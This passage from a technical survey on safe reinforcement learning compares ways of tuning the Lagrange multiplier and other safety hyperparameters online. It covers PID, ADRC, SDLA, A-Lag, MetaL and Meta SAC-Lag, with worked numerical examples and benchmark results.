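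An operator with several similar systems can use records of earlier learning instead. *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* (2025) calculates how many past tasks are enough to choose an exploration setting for a new one, if all the tasks come from the same distribution. The result covers bandits, whose actions do not affect later states. For full reinforcement learning, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) found little work that used such methods to guide deployed learners when data was scarce.

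## Adjusting the penalty for unsafe behaviour during learning

Recorded data can help an operator choose settings in advance, but the penalty a learner needs keeps changing as it learns on the real system. Many safe learning algorithms therefore adjust the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on cost when it is subtracted from reward, at every update. It is the safety setting that learners most often tune online. The usual rule raises $\lambda$ when measured cost is over budget and lowers it when cost is under budget. This rule doesn't need separate trials of different values, but it relies on violations to find the right penalty, and its simplest form can make cost swing above and below the budget throughout training.

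### From a budget to a penalty

The Lagrangian combines a policy's expected reward $J(\pi)$, its expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ and the budget $d$ in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The learner chooses $\pi$ to make this expression as large as possible, and the algorithm chooses $\lambda$ to make it as small as possible. If the policy is within budget, $\lambda = 0$ gives the smallest value, which is the reward alone. If the policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression without limit. A policy can therefore achieve a high value under the worst $\lambda$ only if it meets the budget.

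The algorithm moves $\lambda$ gradually, against the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$, which is $-(J_c - d)$. The update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where $K_I$ is the multiplier's own learning rate. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40 and $K_I = 0.01$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15. The next policy update then maximises $J - \lambda J_c$ with the new value.

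A fixed penalty is hard to choose by hand. Suppose a vehicle driving at speed $x$ earns a reward of $10x$ and has a cost of $x^2$, with a budget of 25. If the learner maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, its best speed is $5/\lambda$ and its cost is $25/\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the cost equals the budget. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the cost is 100, four times the budget, and at $\lambda = 2$ it falls to 6.25 but the reward is half what it was at $\lambda = 1$. An engineer would need to know both functions to calculate the right $\lambda$, but the update rule finds it from measured costs.

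### Why the penalty arrives late

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this update is a form of integral control. Each update adds a multiple of the current excess cost to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is proportional to the sum of all past excesses (unless it has hit zero). The sum keeps growing while cost is over budget, even if cost is falling fast. The penalty therefore peaks when the excess reaches zero, a quarter of a cycle after the excess peaked, which control engineers call a 90-degree lag.

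A toy case shows the effect. Suppose the pursuit of reward raises the excess cost $e$ by 1 at every update and the penalty lowers it by $\lambda$:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + 1 - \lambda_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 0.1\,e_t$$

The system is at rest when $e = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Anywhere else, $e^2 + 10(\lambda-1)^2$ grows by exactly 10% at each update, so the swings grow by about 5% (a factor of $\sqrt{1.1}$).

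Adding a proportional term reduces the swings by making the penalty respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated sum. If $\lambda$ equals the sum plus $0.5e$, where $e$ is the current excess, each update multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{0.6}$, a reduction of about 23%. In the table, both versions start with an excess of 1 and an accumulated penalty of 1, but the proportional term immediately adds 0.5 to the second version's penalty.

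| Update | Excess, plain rule | $\lambda$, plain rule | Excess, with proportional term | $\lambda$, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.29 | −0.08 | 1.13 |
| 6 | −0.35 | 1.41 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| 11 | −1.65 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 2.69 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

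Under the plain rule, the penalty is weakest at update 16, just as cost goes over budget again. By update 21, the excess is almost three times what it was at the start.

The toy case exaggerates the problem because it has no damping. In continuous time and one dimension, Stooke and colleagues' analysis reduces to the equation for a weight on a spring:

$$\ddot e + (A + K_P)\,\dot e + K_I\,e = 0$$

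Here $A$ is the friction that comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions, and $K_P$ is the strength of the proportional term. The toy case sets $A$ to zero. A real learner usually has some friction of its own, but an operator can't know how much in advance. The proportional term adds a known amount, set by $K_P$.

The plain rule has another drawback on a live system, even without swings. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the task needs a penalty of 5, then at $K_I = 0.01$ the excesses must add up to at least 500 before $\lambda$ reaches it. With a budget of 25, that is 20 times the permitted cost of an episode. A higher $K_I$ reduces this total, but Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Under that condition, many unsafe policies can act before the penalty takes full effect.

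### PID control

Industrial controllers commonly combine three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, and go by the initials PID. Stooke and colleagues applied the same combination to the multiplier:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\,I + K_D\,\max(0,\ J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\big)$$

where $I$ is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero, and $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost at the previous update. The derivative term responds only to rising cost, so it can act before the budget is broken. Suppose the cost rises from 15 to 23 under a budget of 25, with $K_P = K_D = 0.1$ and $I = 0$. The proportional term contributes −0.2 and the derivative term 0.8, so $\lambda$ is 0.6, while the plain rule would still have it at zero.

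They also divided the learner's objective by $1+\lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise enlarge the policy update and could destabilise learning. Reward and cost then have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, and cost has 90% of the weight at $\lambda = 9$.

The experiments tested these rules with PPO in Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards. In most tasks, the plain rule caused swings in cost or an overshoot that settled slowly. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a proportional term damped the swings at every cost limit tested, from 50 to 200, and kept reward high. In a separate test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give operators of a live system more time to step in.

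Raising $K_I$ alone also reduced the swings, presumably because real training has damping that the toy case lacks. But at $K_I = 0.1$ the multiplier jumped between extremes, so some updates worked almost entirely on reducing cost and others almost entirely on increasing reward, and the final reward was lower. Adding a proportional term lowered total excess cost during training for all values of $K_I$ below 0.1 on the four tasks tested. This is useful for online tuning, where sweeping $K_I$ is impractical. Meta-gradients, which estimate how a setting affects later performance, can be used to adjust $K_I$ during learning.

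The right gains also depend on the units of reward. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, $\lambda$ must be 10 times larger to balance it, and a controller with the old gains takes much longer to reach that value. The same delay can occur if the balance between reward and cost shifts as the learner improves. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

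### Does PID help on other tasks?

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found no significant difference in performance between the PID version and the plain rule, even after considerable tuning. They used TRPO on three simulated tasks, one with a robot arm and two in modified Safety Gym environments. PID did lower mean cost by 5% to 18%. None of the Lagrangian methods converged on the arm task.

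The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that PID made training somewhat more stable, which was the main benefit Stooke and colleagues claimed. Sootla and colleagues used a proportional gain of 0.1, while most of the earlier experiments used 0.25 or 1, although the right gain also depends on the scale of the costs. Their hazards also stayed in fixed places. Stability during training matters more on a live system than in a simulator, so PID may be worth using there even if the finished policy is no better.

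Later results suggest that one set of gains does not suit every task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, ran PPO with the same PID gains on many simulated tasks. When a racing car had to reach a goal, 72% of training episodes exceeded the cost limit with PID, compared with 81% with the plain rule. When the car had to push a box, 71% exceeded it with PID and 58% with the plain rule. An operator who copies gains from a published task could therefore get more violations than with the plain rule.

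### Estimating what pushes the cost up

Zhang and colleagues replaced PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering that estimates unknown influences and cancels them. They model the cost's second derivative as

$$\ddot J_c = f - \lambda$$

where $f$ is everything other than the penalty that affects the trend in cost, including noise and changes in the policy. If $\lambda$ is 2 but the trend falls by only 0.5, then $f$ must be 1.5. A component called an observer makes a smoothed estimate $\hat f$ of this kind from the measured costs. The multiplier is then

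$$\lambda = k_p\,(J_c - r) + k_d\,(\dot J_c - \dot r) + \hat f - \ddot r$$

with negative values raised to zero. The estimate $\hat f$ counters the disturbance directly, so the controller doesn't have to wait for a long sum of excesses to build up.

The target $r$ is not the cost limit itself. It starts at the learner's current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If the initial cost is $c_0$ and is neither rising nor falling, the target is

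$$r(t) = d + (c_0 - d)(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

where $c_r$ sets the speed. The purpose is to avoid a sudden large penalty at the start, which can set off the swings described above. But it also means that the controller deliberately permits excess cost early in training. With a limit of 25, an initial cost of 75 and $c_r = 0.1$, the target is still 62 after 10 updates, 45 after 20 and 30 after 40. The permitted excess adds up to about 1,000, or 40 times the limit. In a simulator this is a sensible way to stabilise learning, but on a live system it is a schedule of real violations.

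If the starting policy is safe, the same formula makes the controller more cautious. With an initial cost of 5, the target rises to only 10 after 10 updates and 17 after 20, so the controller resists a sudden increase in cost well before it reaches 25. This is a better way to use the method on real equipment, if a safe policy is available.

The benchmark combined three simulated robots with four tasks and used OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues ran four base algorithms with five random seeds each: PPO, TRPO, and two that learn from stored experience, DDPG and TD3. The table shows the percentage of training episodes that exceeded the limit of 25 when the racing car had to reach a goal.

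| Base algorithm | Plain rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| DDPG | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

The paper reports reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match a comparison with PID at the best of three values of $k_p$, in a test of PPO on the racing-car task. However, an appendix table gives the same ADRC results for TRPO on a different task, so it is unclear which experiment they came from. In the five-seed comparison for PPO on the racing-car task, the reductions relative to PID were 35%, 55% and 39%. These are still considerable, but almost half of the training episodes exceeded the limit.

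Removing either the observer's adaptive gain or the moving target raised the violation rate for PPO on this task from 33% to between 54% and 65%. The lenient start therefore seems to prevent more violations later than it permits early on, at least when the first policy is unsafe. ADRC sometimes reduced reward as well as violations. With TRPO on a simulated hopping robot, it cut violations from 39% of training episodes to 1%, but reward was 25% lower.

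ADRC still has to be tuned. When a car had to push a box, PPO using ADRC with $k_p = 1$ exceeded the limit in 86% of episodes, compared with 67% using PID and 46% using the plain rule. The theory gives a minimum gain for the observer, but that minimum depends on how sharply the disturbance can vary. The algorithm estimates this from costs it has already measured, so a sudden new disturbance could vary more sharply than estimated. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that individual episodes will be safe.

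### Matching the learning rate to the penalty

The policy's learning rate and the multiplier $\lambda$ affect each other. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with PPO at fixed penalties. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at $\lambda = 1$, but 0.0003 worked better at $\lambda = 5$. Since $\lambda$ changes throughout training, no constant learning rate is likely to suit every stage.

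The reason is the curvature that also limited safe step sizes for Papini and colleagues. If the reward's curvature is at most $L_R$ and the cost's is at most $L_C$, the curvature of the penalised objective is at most $L_R + \lambda L_C$. A larger penalty therefore calls for a smaller step. Chen and colleagues derived two formulas for the policy's learning rate $\eta$ and simplified them for practical use:

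$$\eta = \frac{H_1}{\lambda + H_2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \eta = \frac{H_1'}{(\lambda + H_2')^2}$$

With the paper's values for the linear formula, $H_1 = 0.001$ and $H_2 = 3$, the learning rate falls from 0.00033 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.000125 at $\lambda = 5$. Only the policy's learning rate adapts. The multiplier has a constant learning rate in the theory and follows a PID rule with fixed gains in the experiments.

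The quadratic formula could correct a learner that is far over budget less strongly than one that is moderately over, unless the software rescales the update in some other way. In a plain gradient update, $\lambda\eta$ sets how strongly the learner is pushed to reduce cost. Under the linear formula, this product rises with $\lambda$ and then levels off. Under the quadratic formula with the paper's value of $H_2' = 6$, it peaks at $\lambda = 6$ and falls to 38% of the peak at $\lambda = 50$.

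On four simulated tasks with five runs each, both formulas matched or beat the best of four constant learning rates. They were also less sensitive to their own settings when Chen and colleagues multiplied the constant learning rate, $H_1$ and $H_1'$ by the same eight factors, from 0.2 to 4, on the car task with a cost limit of 10.

| Learning rate | Average reward over the eight factors | Standard deviation of reward | Average cost |
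|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41 | 9.0 |
| Linear formula | 529 | 16 | 11.0 |
| Quadratic formula | 531 | 15 | 9.9 |

The adaptive learning rates made reward higher and more predictable, but the constant learning rate had the lowest average cost. This is a reason for operators concerned mainly with safety to adapt the learning rate only alongside a good rule for the multiplier.

### Solving for the penalty from each batch

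In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate a new multiplier from each batch of episodes instead of making a small change to the old one. This doesn't work with the ordinary Lagrangian, because for a fixed policy the best $\lambda$ is zero when cost is under budget and the largest permitted value when it is over, so the penalty would switch between extremes.

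Their method, SDLA, solves a modified problem whose answer changes smoothly. Unless the multiplier is at its lower or upper limit, it satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(\bar c + m(\lambda) - d\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the batch's average cost, $\beta$ sets the strength of the response, and $m(\lambda)$ is a second average cost that gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty. The learner is most likely to imitate these episodes, so their cost gives an early indication of how the policy will change. A temperature setting controls the weighting. At the default of 1, an episode that scores 5 points higher gets about 150 times the weight, so the second average may depend on very few episodes.

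The penalty can start before average cost reaches the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the average cost is 15, and the most rewarding episodes cost about 20. The two costs add up to 35, which exceeds the budget, so $\lambda$ is positive. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost reaches half the budget. A 15-step search finds the solution for each batch, so the multiplier needs no learning rate. The method still requires choosing $\beta$, the temperature and the upper limit.

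Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with the plain rule on two simulated walking robots, using PPO, a limit of 25 and five runs. The plain rule exceeded the limit in 38.7% of updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d, compared with 6.7% and 13.0% for SDLA. SDLA reduced the average overshoot by 94% on Ant and 71% on Walker2d. Its multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as the plain rule's, so a steadier multiplier is not necessarily safer.

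Some of the improvement comes from penalising earlier. To isolate this effect, the researchers tested a simpler version with a fixed threshold that also starts the penalty at half the budget when all episodes have the same cost. This version was over the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant and 74.1% on Swimmer, compared with 6.7% and 27.1% for SDLA. An operator could therefore get part of the benefit with any Lagrangian method by setting the algorithm's target well below the real budget.

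In a second benchmark, HASARD, the learner's input is a first-person camera view. SDLA was the only method whose average cost met the budget in all 18 settings. It often stayed far below the budget, while PID control typically ended within about 1 unit of it, sometimes above. SDLA's larger margin is valuable on a live system because cost estimates are noisy. However, the figures for violations during training compare SDLA only with the plain rule and its own variants, not with PID. The convergence proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

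### Changing the penalty without retraining

A multiplier normally affects behaviour only after the learner has updated its policy. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, presents a method that removes this delay. The policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, trained beforehand on records of other learners. Its weights stay fixed after deployment, and it adapts to a new task by taking the history of its own actions and results as input.

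The method, A-Lag, adds a component that predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action. It then changes the policy's probabilities to

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$$

Suppose a risky action has a probability of 70% and a predicted cost of 2, while a safe action has a probability of 30% and no predicted cost. Setting the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 1 lowers the risky action's probability to 24%. After each episode, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to any cost over the budget or falls in proportion to any unused budget.

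This is still integral control, but it should be much less prone to swings because the penalty affects the next action. In the toy case, $\lambda$ changed how fast the cost moved. If the excess itself is instead $1 - \lambda$, the same update shrinks it by 10% an episode without swings. Lowering $\lambda$ also restores the old action probabilities at once, whereas a learner that has updated its weights under a bad penalty may take a long time to recover. In practice, the growing history also affects the policy, so the response won't be as simple.

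Kwon and colleagues tested A-Lag in five simulated environments, including navigation among hidden hazards and running under a hidden speed limit. With the adjustment, average cost per episode was lower in all five and final reward was lower in four. They proved that, for a fixed history, a higher $\lambda$ never raises the predicted cost of the next action. This doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet its budget, because the component can't predict costs more than one step ahead, such as a vessel overheating 50 steps after a bad action.

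The multiplier also starts at zero in every deployment, so the first episode has no extra protection. On a live system, it would be safer to start with a high value and lower it as episodes stay under budget, although the policy might then explore too little to identify the task.

### What a limit on average cost leaves unprotected

All of these controllers try to keep average cost near or below a target, and an average can be acceptable while individual policies are dangerous. Under the plain rule, the average excess over $T$ updates is at most

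$$\frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{K_I\,T}$$

As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, this goes to zero however large the swings are. A learner that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 meets a limit of 25 on average, even though half of its policies have twice that cost. Chen and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers the average over all the policies during training.

The average also doesn't show how costs differ between episodes. The next table gives Sootla and colleagues' costs from training on two navigation tasks. The budget for the first task is 20. In their own method, Sauté, the learner can observe how much of its budget is left in the current episode and is penalised heavily once the budget is gone.

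| Task and method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, plain rule | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Point robot, PID | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| Point robot, Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, plain rule | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Car, PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Car, Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the point robot, PID met the budget on average, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. On the car task, PID had a lower mean than the plain rule but a worse 99th percentile, so choosing by the mean would select the controller with the more extreme episodes. Sauté did far better, but its mean was 0.2 and its 99th percentile was zero, so the few episodes with any cost averaged around 20 or more. Sootla and colleagues also say that their method does not address violations during training. Its limit applies to every episode only once the learner has found a good policy.

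Rare accidents are hard for any of these rules to detect. Suppose the budget is 0.01 violations per episode, the current policy's true rate is 0.02, and each update uses 20 episodes. About 67% of batches will contain no violation, and the plain rule will lower the penalty after each of them, even though the true rate is twice the budget. A derivative term doesn't help, because the measured violation rate stays at zero until an accident happens. As with Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone, a measure of closeness to the limit would give earlier warning.

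With a budget of zero, the excess can never be negative, so under the plain rule every violation raises $\lambda$ permanently. The penalty may eventually become strong enough to stop the violations, but only after enough of them have happened, and by then it may also have stopped the learner from doing anything useful. If even one serious violation is unacceptable, the system needs protection that works from the first action, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

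## Letting the learner adjust its own settings by gradient

Rules that adjust the safety penalty have their own settings, such as the multiplier's learning rate $K_I$, and a poor choice can leave a system above its safety limit for a long time. A meta-gradient method learns such a setting along with the policy. After each update, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have produced a better policy, then moves the setting in that direction. This needs no separate trials, but the policy is "better" only by the measure the designers chose. One safety algorithm uses this method to adjust the safety limit itself.

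### Differentiating through an update

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\eta$ the hyperparameter. The learner first updates the policy on a batch of experience $\tau$:

$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \eta)$$

It then scores the new policy on a second batch $\tau'$ with an outer objective $J'$, and uses the chain rule to find how the score depends on $\eta$:

$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J'(\tau', \theta')}{\partial \theta'}\;\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

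The derivative $d\theta'/d\eta$ measures how much the updated policy changes with the setting, and $\partial J'/\partial\theta'$ measures how much the score changes with the updated policy.

Suppose the example controller's mean output $\mu$ is 0.6, its return is $-(\mu-0.7)^2$, and its learning rate is 0.1. The slope of the return at 0.6 is 0.2, so the update moves the mean to $0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. On the second batch, the slope at 0.62 is 0.16. The meta-gradient is the product of the two slopes, $0.16 \times 0.2 = 0.032$. It is positive, so a higher learning rate would have increased the return. With a step size of 1 for the hyperparameter, the learning rate rises to $0.1 + 0.032 = 0.132$.

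If noise in the first batch had given a slope of −0.2 instead, the mean would have moved the wrong way, to 0.58. The second batch would then give a slope of 0.24, so the meta-gradient would be −0.048 and the learning rate would fall to 0.052. The learning rate therefore grows when successive batches give slopes of the same sign and shrinks when the signs are opposite.

This calculation does not keep the output within the limit of 1.0. If reward peaked at an output of 1.1, the meta-gradient would be 0.8, or 25 times as large, and the learning rate would rise quickly as the controller moved toward an unsafe output.

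A meta-gradient method computes only one candidate policy at each update, while HOOF, the method that tunes from recorded data, computes many. But meta-gradients work only for settings that change the update smoothly, such as a learning rate, discount factor or entropy weight.

### From two settings to twenty-one

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) made the method known with *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, in which they tuned the discount factor and one related setting while a learner played 57 Atari video games. They scored each updated policy with a fixed discount factor chosen by hand, so the learner couldn't improve its score just by ignoring distant rewards.

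*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to 21 settings. Its learner reached a median score of 364% of human performance on Atari, compared with 243% for the same base algorithm with fixed settings. Part of the gain came from extra learning tasks added at the same time. The outer objective still had hand-chosen settings, including a discount factor of 0.995 that had worked well in earlier Atari experiments. An operator with a new system would have to choose these values without such experiments.

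### MetaL: tuning how fast the penalty changes

In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) introduced MetaL. This algorithm keeps the plain rule that raises the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ when cost exceeds the budget $d$, but uses meta-gradients to learn the rate $K_I$ at which $\lambda$ changes. Defining the rate as $K_I = k e^{\eta}$, with $k$ fixed, keeps it positive for any value of $\eta$.

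The outer loss is the squared error of the learner's value estimate on a second batch:

$$L = \delta^2, \qquad \delta = r - \lambda' c + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $\lambda'$ is the updated multiplier and $c$ is the cost of the recorded step. Calian and colleagues also tried the loss that trains the policy, but using it alone gave the worst results. They suggest that the value error works better because this learner needs accurate value estimates to find good actions.

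When the value network's own learning rate is small, the change in $\eta$ is roughly proportional to

$$\delta \; c \; K_I \,(J_c - d)$$

where $J_c$ is the measured cost. Suppose the learner is over budget and a costly step turns out better than predicted, so $\delta$ is positive. A larger penalty would bring the result closer to the prediction, so $K_I$ rises. If the same step turns out worse than predicted, $K_I$ falls, even though the learner is still over budget. The outer loss measures how well the learner predicts penalised reward, and it only indirectly measures safety.

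The experiments used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Runs lasted 20,000 episodes, with eight random seeds, and the multiplier started at zero. The constraints ranged from easy to impossible to satisfy, and the table averages over all these conditions. Overshoot is the average cost above the limit at the end of training, and the combined score is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

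| Method | Return | Overshoot | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Plain multiplier rule | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Fixed multiplier of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL had the best combined score, but its overshoot was over 40% higher than the plain rule's. The score gives overshoot a weight of 1,000, and the plain rule would beat MetaL if that weight were above about 3,700. A fixed multiplier of 0.1 came close to MetaL overall, but it failed completely on one version of the humanoid task, and an operator would have to know the value in advance.

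Much of MetaL's advantage comes from tasks where the learner can't meet the limit. On the cart task, the plain rule kept raising the penalty until the learner achieved very little. In MetaL, $K_I$ fell almost to zero, the multiplier stopped changing, and the learner earned what reward it could under that penalty. This is reasonable for an energy target that someone set too low, but with a safety limit, the algorithm stops responding to a violation because the violation persists.

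MetaL could also be slow to start responding again. The change in $\eta$ is proportional to $K_I$, so $K_I$ can barely grow once it is near zero, even if a repair to the machine makes the limit achievable. Calian and colleagues say they designed MetaL for soft constraints, where violations are undesirable but not catastrophic. Their results describe behaviour at the end of training, not how many violations occurred before then.

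### Meta SAC-Lag: tuning exploration and the limit

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) goes further by also learning the safety limit. The algorithm combines SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and uses meta-gradients to tune both the safety threshold $d$ and the entropy weight, which controls exploration.

The threshold applies to a learned risk estimate $Q_c$, the discounted probability that the policy will cause a violation. After each action on the system, the algorithm makes these updates in order:

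1. Train the networks that estimate reward, $Q_r$, and risk, $Q_c$, from stored experience.
2. Raise the multiplier $\lambda$ if the average risk estimate is above $d$, or lower it if the estimate is below $d$.
3. Update the policy to increase $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ plus the entropy bonus.
4. Draw another batch of stored states and adjust $d$ to increase the average of $\lambda Q_c - Q_r$ under the new policy.
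5. Adjust the entropy weight to increase $Q_r - \lambda(Q_c - d)$, measured at the states where episodes begin.

The objective for the threshold is the policy's objective with the sign reversed and the entropy bonus left out. Honari and colleagues explain that the threshold should reflect the policy's worst-case performance. By their derivation, the change in $d$ is proportional to

$$-\,\nabla Q_c \cdot \big(\nabla Q_r - \lambda \nabla Q_c\big)$$

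where the gradients are with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose the policy has one parameter, and raising it by 1 adds 5 to the estimated reward and 0.2 to the estimated risk. With $\lambda = 10$, the expression is $-0.2 \times (5 - 2) = -0.6$, so the threshold falls. With $\lambda = 100$, it is $-0.2 \times (5 - 20) = 3$, so the threshold rises.

The threshold therefore tightens while the learner still gains from taking risks, and loosens once the penalty outweighs the reward. This may help balance reward and penalty, but it contradicts the paper's statement that the gradient always pushes the policy toward safety.

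The entropy weight responds to the penalised reward, so it tends to fall when exploration causes serious failures. Earlier methods tuned exploration for reward alone, so this is a sensible change. The learned threshold has no direct effect on the entropy update, because the second derivatives that would connect them are zero in the type of neural network the researchers used.

### Results on five simulated tasks

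Honari and colleagues compared Meta SAC-Lag with several alternatives on five tasks. A humanoid had to move forward without falling or going too fast, a mobile robot arm had to close a drawer without entering a forbidden area, and a car had to drive in circles between two walls. Another arm had to push a box without toppling it, and a robotic hand had to rotate an egg without dropping it or pressing harder than 20 newtons. Each episode ended at the first violation, so the violation rate is the share of episodes that had one.

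The table compares Meta SAC-Lag with the plain Lagrangian version of SAC, which uses a fixed threshold. The last column shows a related algorithm that learns the entropy weight but also keeps the threshold fixed.

| Task | Return, plain | Return, Meta SAC-Lag | Violation rate, plain | Violation rate, Meta SAC-Lag | Violation rate, fixed threshold and learned entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
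| Humanoid | 956 | 813 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Drawer | 2.2 | 63.1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Car | 11.7 | 13.8 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Box | −6.6 | 7.5 | 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Egg | 129 | 115 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Meta SAC-Lag had the lowest violation rate of all the methods on the drawer, box and egg tasks. It was less safe than the plain version on the other two tasks, with about three times as many violations as the plain version on the car task. The results table gives no spread between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

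The improvement on the box task probably has little to do with the learned threshold, because the algorithm with a fixed threshold did almost as well. The drawer task is better evidence for the full method, since every algorithm with a fixed threshold had a violation rate of at least 0.69 there. Meta SAC-Lag still had a violation in one of every five episodes on that task, which would be unacceptable for most real machines.

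The method also depended on earlier tuning. Honari and colleagues started its multiplier at the values they had tuned for the plain version: 10 on two tasks, 100 on two others and 1,000 on the box task. An operator would need some way to choose a starting value from this range before the learner's first action.

### Learning to pour coffee on a real robot

Honari and colleagues also trained Meta SAC-Lag on a real Kinova Gen3 robot arm, making it one of the few online tuning methods tested on hardware. The arm had to carry a mug of coffee to a second cup and pour. The learner controlled the mug's speed in three directions and how fast it tilted. Until the mug came within 5 centimetres of the target, the learner received a penalty proportional to the distance between them. After that, it received a reward for the correct tilt. A collision or a spill counted as a violation.

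The researchers trained other copies of the learner in simulation, with different rewards and constraints, and ran the resulting policies on the same arm. Directly rewarding low acceleration tended to raise the success rate. Treating spills as violations reduced jerk, the abruptness of the arm's movement, but left acceleration about the same. The learner trained on the real arm, without the acceleration reward, performed comparably to those trained in simulation, though sensor noise and wear on the system slightly reduced its performance.

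The paper reports jerk, acceleration and success rates, but not how many times the arm spilled coffee or hit something during training. An arm that moves smoothly by the end of training may still have spilled many times along the way. The researchers also didn't compare the algorithm with a fixed-threshold method on the arm, so the experiment can't show whether tuning by gradient made training safer. It shows that the algorithm can learn a useful task on real equipment, in a setting where a spill does little harm.

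### A risk estimate that covers 2.5 steps

The learned threshold is hard to interpret because the risk estimate uses a discount factor of 0.6, which the researchers set by hand for all five simulated tasks. This gives an effective horizon of only 2.5 steps. A violation that is certain to happen on the next step has an estimated risk of 0.6, but the estimate falls to 0.36 if the violation is two steps away and to 0.006 if it is ten steps away.

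The fixed thresholds in the comparison ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, so a policy could be two steps from certain failure and still be within the limit. If a policy has the same probability $p$ of a violation at every step, its estimated risk is

$$\frac{0.6\,p}{0.4 + 0.6\,p}$$

The estimate reaches 0.5 only when $p$ is 67%. With $p = 0.1\%$, it is 0.0015, even though 63% of 1,000-step episodes would end in a violation.

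Such thresholds hardly constrain the policy unless the network greatly overestimates risk. The multiplier falls whenever the estimate is below the threshold, so its starting value may have done more to prevent violations in these experiments than the threshold did.

Meta SAC-Lag starts with a threshold of 1, the highest value the risk estimate can take. Every policy satisfies that limit, so the multiplier cannot rise until the threshold falls. Early protection again depends on the starting multiplier, which the algorithm does not choose.

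A short risk horizon can still suit hazards that follow quickly from their cause, such as tipping over a box.

### Who should set the limit?

The argument for learning the threshold is that choosing it by hand is also dangerous. In the thesis *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which includes the same work, Honari (2024) points out that people usually find these settings by extensive trial and error. A bad value can make training fail or cause catastrophic damage. Testing a single set of values may take millions of steps, and on a live robot each test risks an accident.

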